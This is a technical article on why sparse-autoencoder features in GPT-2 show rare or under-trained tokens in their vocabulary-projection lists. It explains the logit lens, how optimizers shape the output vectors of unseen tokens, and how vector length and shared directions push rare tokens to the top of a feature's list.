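# Rare-token and junk features in sparse autoencoders, and the reliability of token-list labels

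## Sparse autoencoders, the output matrix and token-list labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector belongs to one feature, a unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. Ideally, a feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a verb form. But features come without names, and one layer of a model may have tens of thousands of them. A quick way to name a feature is to multiply its vector by the output matrix, which the language model uses to score possible next tokens (the words, word pieces and symbols of its vocabulary), and list the highest-scoring tokens. Many of these lists make sense at a glance. Others contain rare names, fragments of characters or strings that rarely appeared in the model's training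 data. A reader then has to decide whether the feature is faulty, the list is misleading, or the list is right and the feature represents something odd.

A feature on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows the difficulty. It comes from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its ten highest-scoring tokens have scores between 0.80 and 0.99. Six of them are common on internet forums, which suggests the label "forum pages": "Guest", "Reply", "Posts", "Member", and "Joined" with and without a leading space. Two more are fragments of characters, which the page prints as "ð" and "à¼". Another, " TheNitromeFan" (0.81), is a Reddit username, which might fit the forum label or might be there for an unrelated reason. The highest-scoring token, "ombat", fits neither the forum label nor any of the other tokens.

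Another feature from the same layer is even harder to interpret. Its top tokens on Neuronpedia include "StreamerBot" (0.64), " RandomRedditor" (0.62) and eight single characters such as "ġ", "ě" and "À", all at 0.62 or 0.63. GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, each displayed as a character. Six of these eight characters stand for control codes, and the other two stand for bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 text. The feature's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly ordinary words, such as "collector", "friend" and "trivial". What a reader can infer from such lists depends on how the scores are computed.

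### How a language model scores tokens

GPT-2 splits its input into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. For each token, it looks up a vector in an embedding matrix and adds a vector for the token's position. The sum then passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because every layer only adds to it, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats the final state as a linear combination of everything earlier components added. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed to a prediction.

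After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. It then multiplies the result by the output matrix, also known as the unembedding, which holds one vector u_t for every token t. The inner product is that token's logit:

logit_t = norm(h) · u_t

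where h is the final state of the residual stream. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a score of 0.62 for " RandomRedditor" has no meaning alone. It matters only by comparison with the scores of the other 50,256 tokens.

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which means it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Other models have untied embeddings, with a separate matrix for each job.

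### What the autoencoder learns

Let x be the residual stream vector at some layer. The autoencoder computes feature activations z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

σ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W_enc is the encoder direction of feature i, and the feature is active when the inner product of x with that column, plus a bias, exceeds zero. Row i of W_dec is the decoder direction d_i. The feature adds this vector, multiplied by its activation z_i, to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder directions can differ. The autoencoders behind the GPT-2 lists above have 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Implementation details vary. For example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studies a one-layer model, treats each decoder direction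 as a unit vector and subtracts the decoder bias from x before encoding.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term, the sum of the feature activations, pushes most of them to zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the sparsity term the network could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything, while a large λ makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations, which sets the sparsity directly.

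Neither term in the training loss involves tokens or the output matrix. Bricken and colleagues point out that because training doesn't depend on a feature's downstream effects, those effects can be used to check the feature afterwards. But this also means that nothing in training pushes a decoder direction towards a readable token list. Bricken and colleagues also say that people should be able to describe when a good feature is active, and to describe its effects in a way that agrees with that description. Token lists help describe the effects, and labels from activating text (the passages on which a feature fires) help describe when it is active.

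Bricken and colleagues also found that some units stop firing during training, and they periodically reset those units' encoder weights to avoid wasting capacity. A feature that never fires still has a decoder direction, and any vector, even a random one, has ten tokens that score highest against it.

### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection is the procedure that produces the list. For feature i it runs as follows.

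1. Take the decoder direction d_i.
2. Normalise it. Dividing by its length makes scores comparable between features and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. A stricter version also applies the centring and the learned scale of the model's final normalisation, which can change the ranking.
3. Multiply by the output matrix. This gives a score s_t = d_i · u_t for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the scores. The tokens at the top form the positive list and those at the bottom the negative list.

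Practice is loose about the normalising step. The formula that Zhang and colleagues give is simply the feature's vector times the output matrix.

The justification is that the residual stream is additive. When feature i is active at strength z_i, it accounts for a component z_i d_i of x. If this component reached the end of the model unchanged, and the divisor in the final normalisation stayed fixed, the logit of token t would change by z_i s_t over that divisor, where s_t is computed with the stricter version of the normalising step. This change is the feature's direct effect. The list omits the indirect effect, which comes from later layers changing their outputs in response to the component. For the two features above, four of GPT-2 small's twelve layers still had to run.

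The method descends from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens applies GPT-2's output step to the activations of intermediate layers, as though the model had stopped there. Early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but in later layers the top tokens became plausible guesses and converged on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Nostalgebraist attributed this to residual connections, which make it easy for a layer to leave the basis of the residual stream unchanged, and to weight decay, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Nostalgebraist also warned that activations probably hold information that can't be expressed as tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later described the logit lens as "often brittle" and proposed a trained replacement.

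The case for the lens is somewhat weaker for features than for activations. An intermediate activation is a state the model passes through, so one can compare its token reading with the model's eventual output. A decoder direction is one of several components active at once, and it has no output of its own for its token reading to converge on.

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, examined the projections for features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most features' scores over the whole vocabulary form a rough bell curve with a few outliers, which are often related words. One feature's highest-scoring tokens all had to do with statistics, but its lowest-scoring tokens had no theme. According to the post, it is rare for both ends of a distribution to be interpretable.

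Their work with Neuronpedia produced dashboards for more than 300,000 features. Each dashboard shows the feature's ten highest and ten lowest tokens, passages on which it fires, how often it fires, and a short explanation written by another language model. On the older GPT-2 pages, the explanations are based on activating text. On a newer page, for a feature of Google's Gemma 3, the explanation type is "np_acts-logits-general", which suggests that the explaining model also sees the token list. If it does, a misleading list can influence a label that looks like independent evidence.

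Tied embeddings add an ambiguity to token lists. In GPT-2, the vector that represents " Carol" as input is also the vector that scores " Carol" as output. A decoder direction that only records that the current token is " Carol" will therefore put " Carol" high on its list, even if the feature does nothing to make the model write that name next. Bloom and Lin found a feature whose list consists of women's names. It fires on " Carol", and also on "ole" when that token completes "Carole", and they could not tell whether the list reflected a prediction or the current token. With untied embeddings, the input vectors are in a separate matrix, so a direction that only records the current token need not put that token high on its list.

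### Four kinds of feature behind similar lists

Some vocabulary entries are under-trained, meaning they appeared so rarely in training, if at all, that the model did not learn to use them. A rare-token feature, in the broad sense, is one whose token list consists mainly of rare or under-trained tokens. At least four situations produce lists containing such tokens, and the right conclusion depends on which one applies.

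- *A feature for a rare token*, or for a small family of them. It fires on the odd tokens or predicts them, and the list names it correctly.
- *A feature that moves rare tokens as a class.* It raises or lowers a large set of seldom-used entries together. The list is a fair sample of the effect, but no single token in it makes a good name.
- *A sound feature with a contaminated list.* It responds to something recognisable, and rare tokens score high for reasons that have nothing to do with its role.
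- *A feature with no function*, a junk feature. The list exists because every vector has one.

A layer 7 feature on Neuronpedia looks like junk and probably belongs with the features for rare tokens. Its positive list contains only single characters, "ģ", "¼", "¤" and seven more, with scores from 1.21 to 1.31. All ten decode to continuation bytes, which UTF-8 uses for the second and later parts of any character outside basic English text. One automatic explanation of the feature reads "text encodings that are likely unusual or corrupted". A feature that fires partway through such a character and raises the scores of the bytes that could complete it should have this list. The explanation doesn't account for " guiActiveUnfocused", a scrap of program code that is second from the bottom of the negative list at −0.84.

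There is a little evidence that models preserve individual rare words across their layers. In nostalgebraist's tests, the word "plasma" stayed unusually legible through GPT-2's layers after its first appearance, perhaps because its rarity caused early layers to preserve it for later copying. The same tests did not show this effect for the pieces of "GPT", so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

Some features act on whole classes of tokens. Bloom and Lin found features that raise roughly half the vocabulary and lower the other half, depending on whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter. For one of these, the pattern was not visible on the dashboard and appeared only when they coloured the full distribution of scores by initial space. In another case, the top ten tokens suggested pairs of capital letters, while the full distribution suggested capitalised tokens in general. The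 " RandomRedditor" feature may similarly separate used from unused tokens, since its top ten scores lie within 0.02 of each other. Near-equal scores also occur without an autoencoder. An Apollo Research dashboard for directions from principal component analysis of GPT-2's activations lists the same contribution, −0.565, for "RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload". This suggests that something in the output matrix itself makes the scores similar, so near-equal scores alone cannot show that the feature's function is to move these tokens.

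Contamination is easiest to suspect when the rest of the list has a clear theme. For a layer 2 feature, Neuronpedia lists "icum" (1.07), "Reddit" (1.06) and " Reddit" (0.99) at the top, and two long runs of the character "³" at the bottom. "Reddit" is a reasonable name here, and the other tokens look like junk. Because ten layers still follow and the output matrix is tied to the input embedding, "Reddit" may well describe what the feature activates on rather than what it predicts. The forum feature with " TheNitromeFan" is harder to judge, since a username does belong on a forum page.

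Absence of function is the hardest of the four to establish, and a token list cannot establish it. One layer 2 feature without an explanation on Neuronpedia has a negative list that runs from "ãĤ¦" through "Interstitial" and "EStream" to "Magikarp". The list looks like rubbish partly because of notation. GPT-2's vocabulary prints the Japanese character ウ as "ãĤ¦", and "éŃĶ", further down, is 魔. "Magikarp" also heads the negative list of another unexplained layer 2 feature, at −0.79, followed by "improper", "unfounded", "dismissing" and "partisan", which resemble the vocabulary of political accusation. A missing explanation is weak evidence that a feature has no function, as it may mean only that nobody has requested one. A feature that never fires on its dashboard may also have a function, because the dashboards sample 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens, and a working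 feature for a sufficiently rare token could fail to fire on any of them.

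## How rarely seen tokens are placed in the output matrix

Training tends to give nearly identical output vectors to tokens that rarely appear in the training data, because the loss moves all of those vectors in the same way. If GPT-2's output vectors for "RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload" were nearly identical, any direction would give the two tokens nearly equal scores.

### Why vocabularies contain tokens the model hardly saw

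Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, often using text that differs from the model's training data. Most use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token even if the model's training data barely contain it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) examined about two dozen open models and found under-trained tokens in all of them.

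Some rarely seen tokens are left over from merging. The merging algorithm keeps every intermediate token, so GPT-2's vocabulary holds " TheNitrome" as well as " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the shorter one appears only when something other than "Fan" follows it. Other rarely seen tokens are single bytes that valid UTF-8 never uses, or numbered placeholders that developers hold in reserve. Some embedding matrices also have spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary.

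Differences in text cleaning have a similar effect. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the newline appears untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. Land and Bartolo suspect a mismatch in how OpenAI normalised its data. This explains why control codes appear beside " RandomRedditor" in the layer 8 list.

A single document can also be enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of code models, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens of dummy Latin to one document about the maximum length of Java variable names. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 3B. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens are words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

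### The gradient on an output vector

Write h̃ for the normalised final state norm(h), so that a token with output vector u_t has the logit z_t = h̃ · u_t. If the true next token is c, the loss on that prediction is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_t is exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_t. The first term contributes −1 if t is the target and nothing otherwise. Since the derivative of z_t with respect to u_t is h̃,

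∂L/∂u_t = (p_t − 1[t = c]) h̃

Gradient descent changes u_t by −η times this gradient, where η is the learning rate. When t is the target, the update adds η(1 − p_t)h̃ to u_t, moving it in the direction of h̃. On every other prediction, the update subtracts ηp_t h̃, moving u_t in the opposite direction.

A token that is never the target only ever moves away. After many predictions, indexed by s, its vector is

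u_t = u_t(start) − η Σ_s p_{t,s} h̃_s

The hidden states in this sum are the same for every token. Only the probabilities p_{t,s} can differ, and at the start of training they are all close to one over the vocabulary size, about 0.00002 for GPT-2. The output vectors of any two unseen tokens therefore drift by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. If the hidden states have a non-zero average m, the drift doesn't cancel out and points roughly along −m. This is the shared rare-token direction. Unseen tokens still differ in their random starting vectors, but weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, gradually erases these if the developers apply it to the output matrix.

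Land and Bartolo suggest, as a working hypothesis, that the model may use this direction to give unseen tokens very negative logits. It could do so reliably if it kept a constant component in its residual stream and the output vectors of those tokens all pointed the opposite way.

The push is proportional to the unseen token's probability, p_t, so it weakens as p_t falls. If the other logits stay fixed, each tenfold drop in p_t takes about ten times as long as the previous one. Under plain gradient descent, an unseen token's vector therefore moves early in training and then almost stops.

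Language models are usually trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each coordinate's update by a running estimate of that coordinate's recent gradient size. For an unseen token the gradients are all tiny, so the divisor is tiny too, and the step is roughly its normal size. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses the limiting case of sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient. In a simplified model with one adjustable number per token and no contexts, the logit of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate η at every step, however improbable the token already is. Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, so its steps do shrink once the gradients are small compared with that constant.

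Tokens that occur only rarely are also affected. Kar studies RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, on a token that arrives at regular intervals. The result depends on κ, the number of training steps between arrivals divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages its gradient sizes. The token's probability settles at 77% of its true frequency when κ = 1 and at 3.4% when κ = 10. The bias was larger at high κ when the token arrived at random intervals. With batches of 4,096 tokens and a common optimizer setting, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about 12 in a million. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens, which lowers that threshold roughly a thousandfold, so there the bias should matter only for extremely rare tokens.

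### A shift that all tokens share

Adam also shifts the average output vector, which is a separate effect from the shared rare-token direction. For any one prediction, the factors (p_t − 1[t = c]) sum to zero over the vocabulary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out that the updates therefore cancel under plain gradient descent, so the average output vector does not move. Adam divides each token's update by that token's own divisor, so the updates need not cancel. Kar trained a small classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. Adam moved the average output vector by 0.66, while plain gradient descent left it unchanged up to rounding error.

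Earlier researchers noticed that output vectors seem to lie in a narrow cone. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) credits Biś and colleagues (2021) with showing that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, and that the cone appears mainly because this centre has moved away from the origin. Adding the same vector to every output vector changes all logits equally, so it affects neither the model's predictions nor the order of a token list. The shared rare-token direction remains after subtracting the average because it is a difference between under-trained tokens and the rest.

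Rare tokens may still drive the general shift. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary as rare. The rare tokens' vectors moved away from the others first, and the rest followed. The researchers scored how evenly all the vectors spread over directions, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.293 in ordinary training and 0.739 when they froze the rare vectors at their starting values. But freezing also stopped the rare vectors from moving towards contexts where their tokens were the right answer, so perplexity on rare tokens, a measure of prediction error, rose from 814 to 3,018.

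In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the part of the gradient that pulls a rare token's vector towards the token's own contexts. They switched off either the push away from contexts with common targets or the push away from contexts with other rare targets. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high when the push from common targets stayed on. They then trained a model in which that push was weaker for rarer tokens. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, and overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

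This is compatible with Adam being the cause. In Kar's account, a token that hasn't appeared for a while is pushed steadily in one direction, and a small divisor magnifies the push, so the rare tokens move the average in that direction too. But Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model, and their rare tokens did occur in the training text. It is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a few hundred unseen tokens could move the average in a large model.

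### What happens on the input side

In a model with untied embeddings, a token's input vector affects the loss only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, the gradient is exactly zero and only weight decay changes the vector. Each step multiplies the vector by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so over a long run it shrinks almost to zero.

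Liu, Sun and colleagues checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, an untied model with public training data, in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026). They found 251 input vectors shorter than 10⁻⁶. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of these vectors, 250 had almost identical lengths, between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which is close to what the multiplication rule predicts for the full training run.

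Liu and colleagues searched 291 model repositories for near-zero input vectors belonging to tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found them in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. Tied models use the same vector to represent a token as input and to score it as output, so the vector gets a gradient update at every prediction during training, which keeps it from collapsing to near zero. GPT-2 is tied, so its input vector for " RandomRedditor" is largely the product of these output-side updates.

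In untied models, output vectors don't shrink to near zero along with the input vectors. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input vectors, and 92% of them had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the median for their vocabulary. A token with a near-zero input vector can therefore still score high on a token list.

### Detecting and counting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo turned both effects into indicators. For tied models, they average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as the impossible bytes, to get a reference vector u_ref. They then compute each token's cosine distance from it:

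C_t = 1 − (u_t · u_ref) / (‖u_t‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A token is likely under-trained if its distance from the reference tokens is small. For untied models, the measure is instead the length of the token's input vector, which needs no reference tokens but depends on how the developers applied weight decay. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, for example, weight decay applied only to the weights in use at each step, so the input vectors of unseen tokens are short but not close to zero.

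An indicator only ranks tokens, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model. They used three highly repetitive prompts that made almost any normal token the obvious continuation. If the model never gave a token a probability of 1% or more, they counted it as confirmed under-trained.

Because OLMo v1.7's training data are open, Land and Bartolo could compare the indicators with the number of times each token appeared in training. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts, over ten orders of magnitude. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 met the criterion, including 175 they had already found by testing only the top 2%.

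| Model | Vocabulary | Embeddings | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | tied | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | untied | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | untied | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | untied | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | untied | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | tied | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
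| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | tied | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | untied | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

The first four rows support the explanation that some tokens are rarely seen because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and the model has only ten confirmed tokens. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has 178.

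The counts are incomplete. Where most of the tested tokens failed, as in Qwen1.5 32B, there are probably more beyond the 2% cut-off. The procedure also leaves out incomplete UTF-8 sequences and tokens that no text can produce, so it skips many of the byte characters that appear in GPT-2's token lists. Because the criterion measures a model's behaviour, counts can differ even between models that share a vocabulary, such as Gemma 2B, which failed on almost four times as many tokens as Gemma 7B.

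Work on newer models has mostly produced lists of candidate tokens, without the prompting step. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, scores each token from the output matrix alone and flags those more than two standard deviations below the mean. This gives 9,819 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (4.9% of the vocabulary), 5,543 for Gemma-2-2B (2.2%) and 5,885 for Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.9%). The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and Miyashita notes that some flagged tokens may be legitimate rare words. In GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest scores belong to reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary, followed by a dense group that includes Chinese lottery and gambling spam. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a large group of tokens have almost the same minimum score, as one would expect if training had left them with near-identical output vectors.

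Liu and colleagues also found near-zero input vectors in recent models. Those in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B include word pieces from Telugu and Basque, and those in Kimi-Linear-48B include chat-formatting markers. So the problem persists in tokenizers newer than GPT-2's, although the affected tokens are now often ordinary text in languages underrepresented in the training data. Tokenizer design can reduce the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two Indian-language tokenizers that shared 90% of their vocabulary. Filling the other 10% with multi-word tokens instead of more word pieces left far fewer tokens close to a set of deliberately unused ones.

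### Token frequency as a direction

Under-trained tokens appear to be the extreme end of a more general pattern. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, start from the formula for a token's log probability and average it over many contexts. With some approximations, this gives

log(average probability of t) ≈ m · u_t − B

where m is again the average hidden state and B is roughly the same for all tokens. How probable a token is overall should thus depend on how far its output vector extends along m. The gradient pushes unseen tokens in the opposite direction, which puts them at the improbable end of the same axis.

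To test the formula, Cho and colleagues ran 8,192 text samples through several models and used linear regression to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability from its output vector. The regression explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2, 86% in Pythia 2.8B and 88% in GPT-J. Only the first few principal components of the output matrix, and a few of its individual dimensions, correlated strongly with probability.

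To test whether the fitted direction affects what the model writes, they also edited the vectors. Moving a token's output vector along this direction raised or lowered its probability by about the intended factor, for factors of up to 20. The edits were considerably less accurate in GPT-2 XL than in the smallest GPT-2.

Models learn this direction early. In Pythia's training checkpoints, the output vectors encoded token frequency in the training data before most of the weights had moved far towards their final values. The gradient at the start of training may explain this. The hidden states then carry little information about context, and every token has probability 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The average update to u_t is therefore about η(f_t − 1/V)m, where f_t is the token's frequency, so u_t moves along m if the token is more frequent than 1/V and against m if it is less frequent.

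### Long vectors and vectors near the centre

Two findings about the length of tokens' output vectors seem to conflict. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) matched GPT-2 small's output vectors to its attention heads, the components that move information between positions. They found that dividing each vector by its length shrinks the norms of less interpretable tokens, which implies that those tokens had long vectors to begin with. If the less interpretable tokens are mostly the improbable ones, as the usernames and code fragments in GPT-2's vocabulary suggest, then improbable tokens have longer output vectors in this model. They subtract the average vector before dividing, because this preserves information about how probable each token is.

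The other finding dates from 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins described "glitch tokens", which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly. According to Miyashita's summary of their work, these tokens clustered near the centroid (the average vector) of the embedding space.

The two findings measure length from different points. Write an output vector as u = c + v, where c is the centroid and v is the token's offset from it. Then

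‖u‖² = ‖c‖² + 2c · v + ‖v‖²

A token near the centroid has a small ‖v‖, but its raw length ‖u‖ is close to ‖c‖, which can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c has length 3 and points along −m, as the shift under Adam would suggest. An unseen token 0.5 further out in the same direction has a raw length of 3.5. A common word that sits 2 units back towards m and 1.5 to the side is 2.5 from the centroid, but its raw length is only 1.8. The unseen token is therefore closer to the centroid even though its raw length is greater. The centroid also counts every vocabulary entry once, however rare, so in a vocabulary made up mostly of uncommon tokens it tends to lie among them. Computing both lengths for the same tokens would show whether GPT-2's glitch tokens follow this pattern.

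Rare and unseen tokens can also differ. Each time a rare token is the target, its output vector is pulled towards that context at nearly full strength, because p_t is close to zero. A few hundred of these pulls give the vector a component that other tokens lack and can move it well away from the centroid. Unseen tokens are never the target and get no such pull, so a claim about improbable tokens in general may not hold for them.

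The length pattern in GPT-2 also does not hold in every model. Miyashita's score is the sum of the absolute values of an output vector's coordinates along the singular directions of the matrix. A low score means the vector is short or lies along only a few of those directions. The reserved entries in GPT-OSS-120B score about 0.63, compared with an average of 9.95, so they are probably shorter than typical vectors, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2.

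The direction of a token's output vector has identified rarely seen tokens more consistently than its length. Land and Bartolo repeated their cosine test on seven models after subtracting the average output vector, and again after removing the first principal component. All versions of the test confirmed 49 tokens for GPT-2 Medium. For Gemma 2B, the original test confirmed 3,161 tokens, subtracting the average raised the count to 3,310, and removing the component lowered it to 2,889. No version was consistently better across the models.

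## Why rare tokens rise to the top of a feature's token list

The output vectors of under-trained tokens lie close together, so a direction that points even slightly towards them raises the scores of hundreds of them at once, leaving little room for other tokens in a list of ten. This happens whether the direction comes from an autoencoder, another method or a random number generator. Rare tokens can also reach the top because their vectors are long, or because of how the person making the list handled the model's final normalisation.

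### A score that the whole group shares

Let v be any direction of length 1, for example a feature's decoder direction. Let c be the average output vector over the whole vocabulary, and let u be the shared rare-token direction, defined here as the average output vector of the under-trained tokens minus c. An under-trained token t then has the output vector

u_t = c + u + r_t

where r_t is whatever distinguishes that token from the rest of its group. Its score is

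v · u_t = v · c + v · u + v · r_t

The term v · c is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the order of the list. A rare token's rank therefore depends on v · u + v · r_t. All rare tokens share v · u, which moves them as a group towards the top of the list when positive and towards the bottom when negative. If the shift is large enough, a dashboard that prints both ends of the list will show rare tokens in either case.

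The length of r_t limits how far a token's score can be from its group's. When v has length 1, the scores of two tokens cannot differ by more than the distance between their output vectors. If v is a random direction in 768 dimensions, the difference is typically about 1/28 of that distance. Alongside their cosine test, Land and Bartolo measure how far each output vector is from the average output vector of the unused tokens, which is roughly the length of r_t.

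The Apollo Research dashboard for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, shows the group moving together. Its numbers are contributions to the logits at particular positions in a text. They change with the context, so they are not plain projections, but they follow the pattern the formula predicts. At the word "a", the five lowest contributions lie between −0.571 and −0.564 and include "RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload". At the name "Grayson", "RandomRedditor" is near the other end of the list, at +0.514. At an ellipsis in another passage, the five lowest contributions lie between −6.957 and −6.934, so the group has moved by almost seven logits while the five tokens differ by 0.023.

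Many of the other tokens at the extremes of this dashboard are the beginnings of longer words: "teasp", "pione", "practition", "tremend", "eleph", "carbohyd". They look like leftovers from the merging procedure that built GPT-2's vocabulary. Of these, only "practition" is on Rumbelow and Watkins' list of 141 glitch tokens, which Yamagiwa and colleagues reprint. The group of tokens that moves together therefore seems to include more than the known glitch tokens.

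### Long vectors and extreme scores

A token's score depends on the length of its output vector as well as its direction. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens with output vectors in 768 dimensions. After subtracting the average vector, the 1% of tokens that are rare have vectors of length 5, and the rest have vectors of length 3. In a random direction, the score of a vector of length L follows a bell curve with standard deviation L/√768, which is 0.180 for the rare tokens and 0.108 for the ordinary ones.

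A score of 0.40 is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for a rare token and 3.7 for an ordinary one. On average, about 6.7 of the 500 rare tokens and 5.4 of the 49,500 ordinary tokens score higher than that. Rare tokens are 1% of the vocabulary but more than half of the tokens above 0.40, even though the direction is random. A moderate difference in length has a large effect because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply.

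The average of 6.7 also hides how unevenly this happens. Suppose that the rare tokens' length of 5 consists of a shared part u of length 4 and an individual part r_t of length 3 at right angles to it (4² + 3² = 5²). The average over all directions stays the same, but the number of rare tokens in any one list now depends on v · u:

| v · u | Share of random directions with at least this value | Rare tokens above 0.40 | Ordinary tokens above 0.40 |
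|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 5.4 |
| 0.144 | 16% | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.289 | 2.3% | 76 | 5.4 |

Most random directions in this example have few or no rare tokens in their top ten, but a small share have almost only rare tokens there. Rare tokens make up at least half of the top ten when v · u is about 0.15 or higher, which is true of roughly one random direction in seven. They make up at least half of the bottom ten for another one in seven.

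A shift of 0.15 requires little alignment. Since u has length 4, the component of v along u need only be about 0.04, which accounts for 0.14% of v's squared length. A component of 0.15 would account for only 2% of the squared length, but it would make v · u equal to 0.6, and about 460 of the 500 rare tokens would typically outrank every ordinary token. A real decoder direction is not random, and it may point towards u because the feature regulates rare tokens. But a component this small could equally be incidental to what the feature represents.

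A sound feature's own tokens have to beat these scores to reach the top of its list. In the same invented vocabulary, a word whose output vector has a cosine of 0.2 with v scores 0.6, which is higher than almost any score produced by chance. A word with a cosine of 0.1 scores 0.3, and in an average random direction about 160 tokens would score higher. A feature can therefore have a coherent theme in its scores even if none of the tokens that fit the theme appear in the top ten.

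Length has the opposite effect in models where rare tokens have shorter vectors than other tokens. With a length of 2 instead of 5, a score of 0.40 would be 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, and almost no rare token would reach it in a random direction. If the shared part u is short, the group's scores also can't shift far together, because v · u can't exceed the length of u. The reserved entries in GPT-OSS-120B may behave this way, since their vectors are probably shorter than average.

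In GPT-2 small, low-frequency tokens tend to have longer output vectors. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how strongly a vector's length correlates with the length of its projection onto the 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream that each attention head's weights define. Across all 144 heads, the mean rank correlation was 0.731, or 0.612 when they subtracted the average vector first. When they also scaled all the vectors to equal length before projecting, the correlation with the original length became weakly negative, at −0.146. The long vectors therefore had large raw projections because of their length, since they were slightly less aligned with the heads than other vectors.

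A 64-dimensional subspace averages out much of the chance variation present in a single direction, so length and score would be less closely related for an individual feature. Yamagiwa and colleagues also note that some glitch tokens have short vectors. In this model, rare tokens are therefore more likely to appear on a list because of their length, but no particular rare token is certain to appear.

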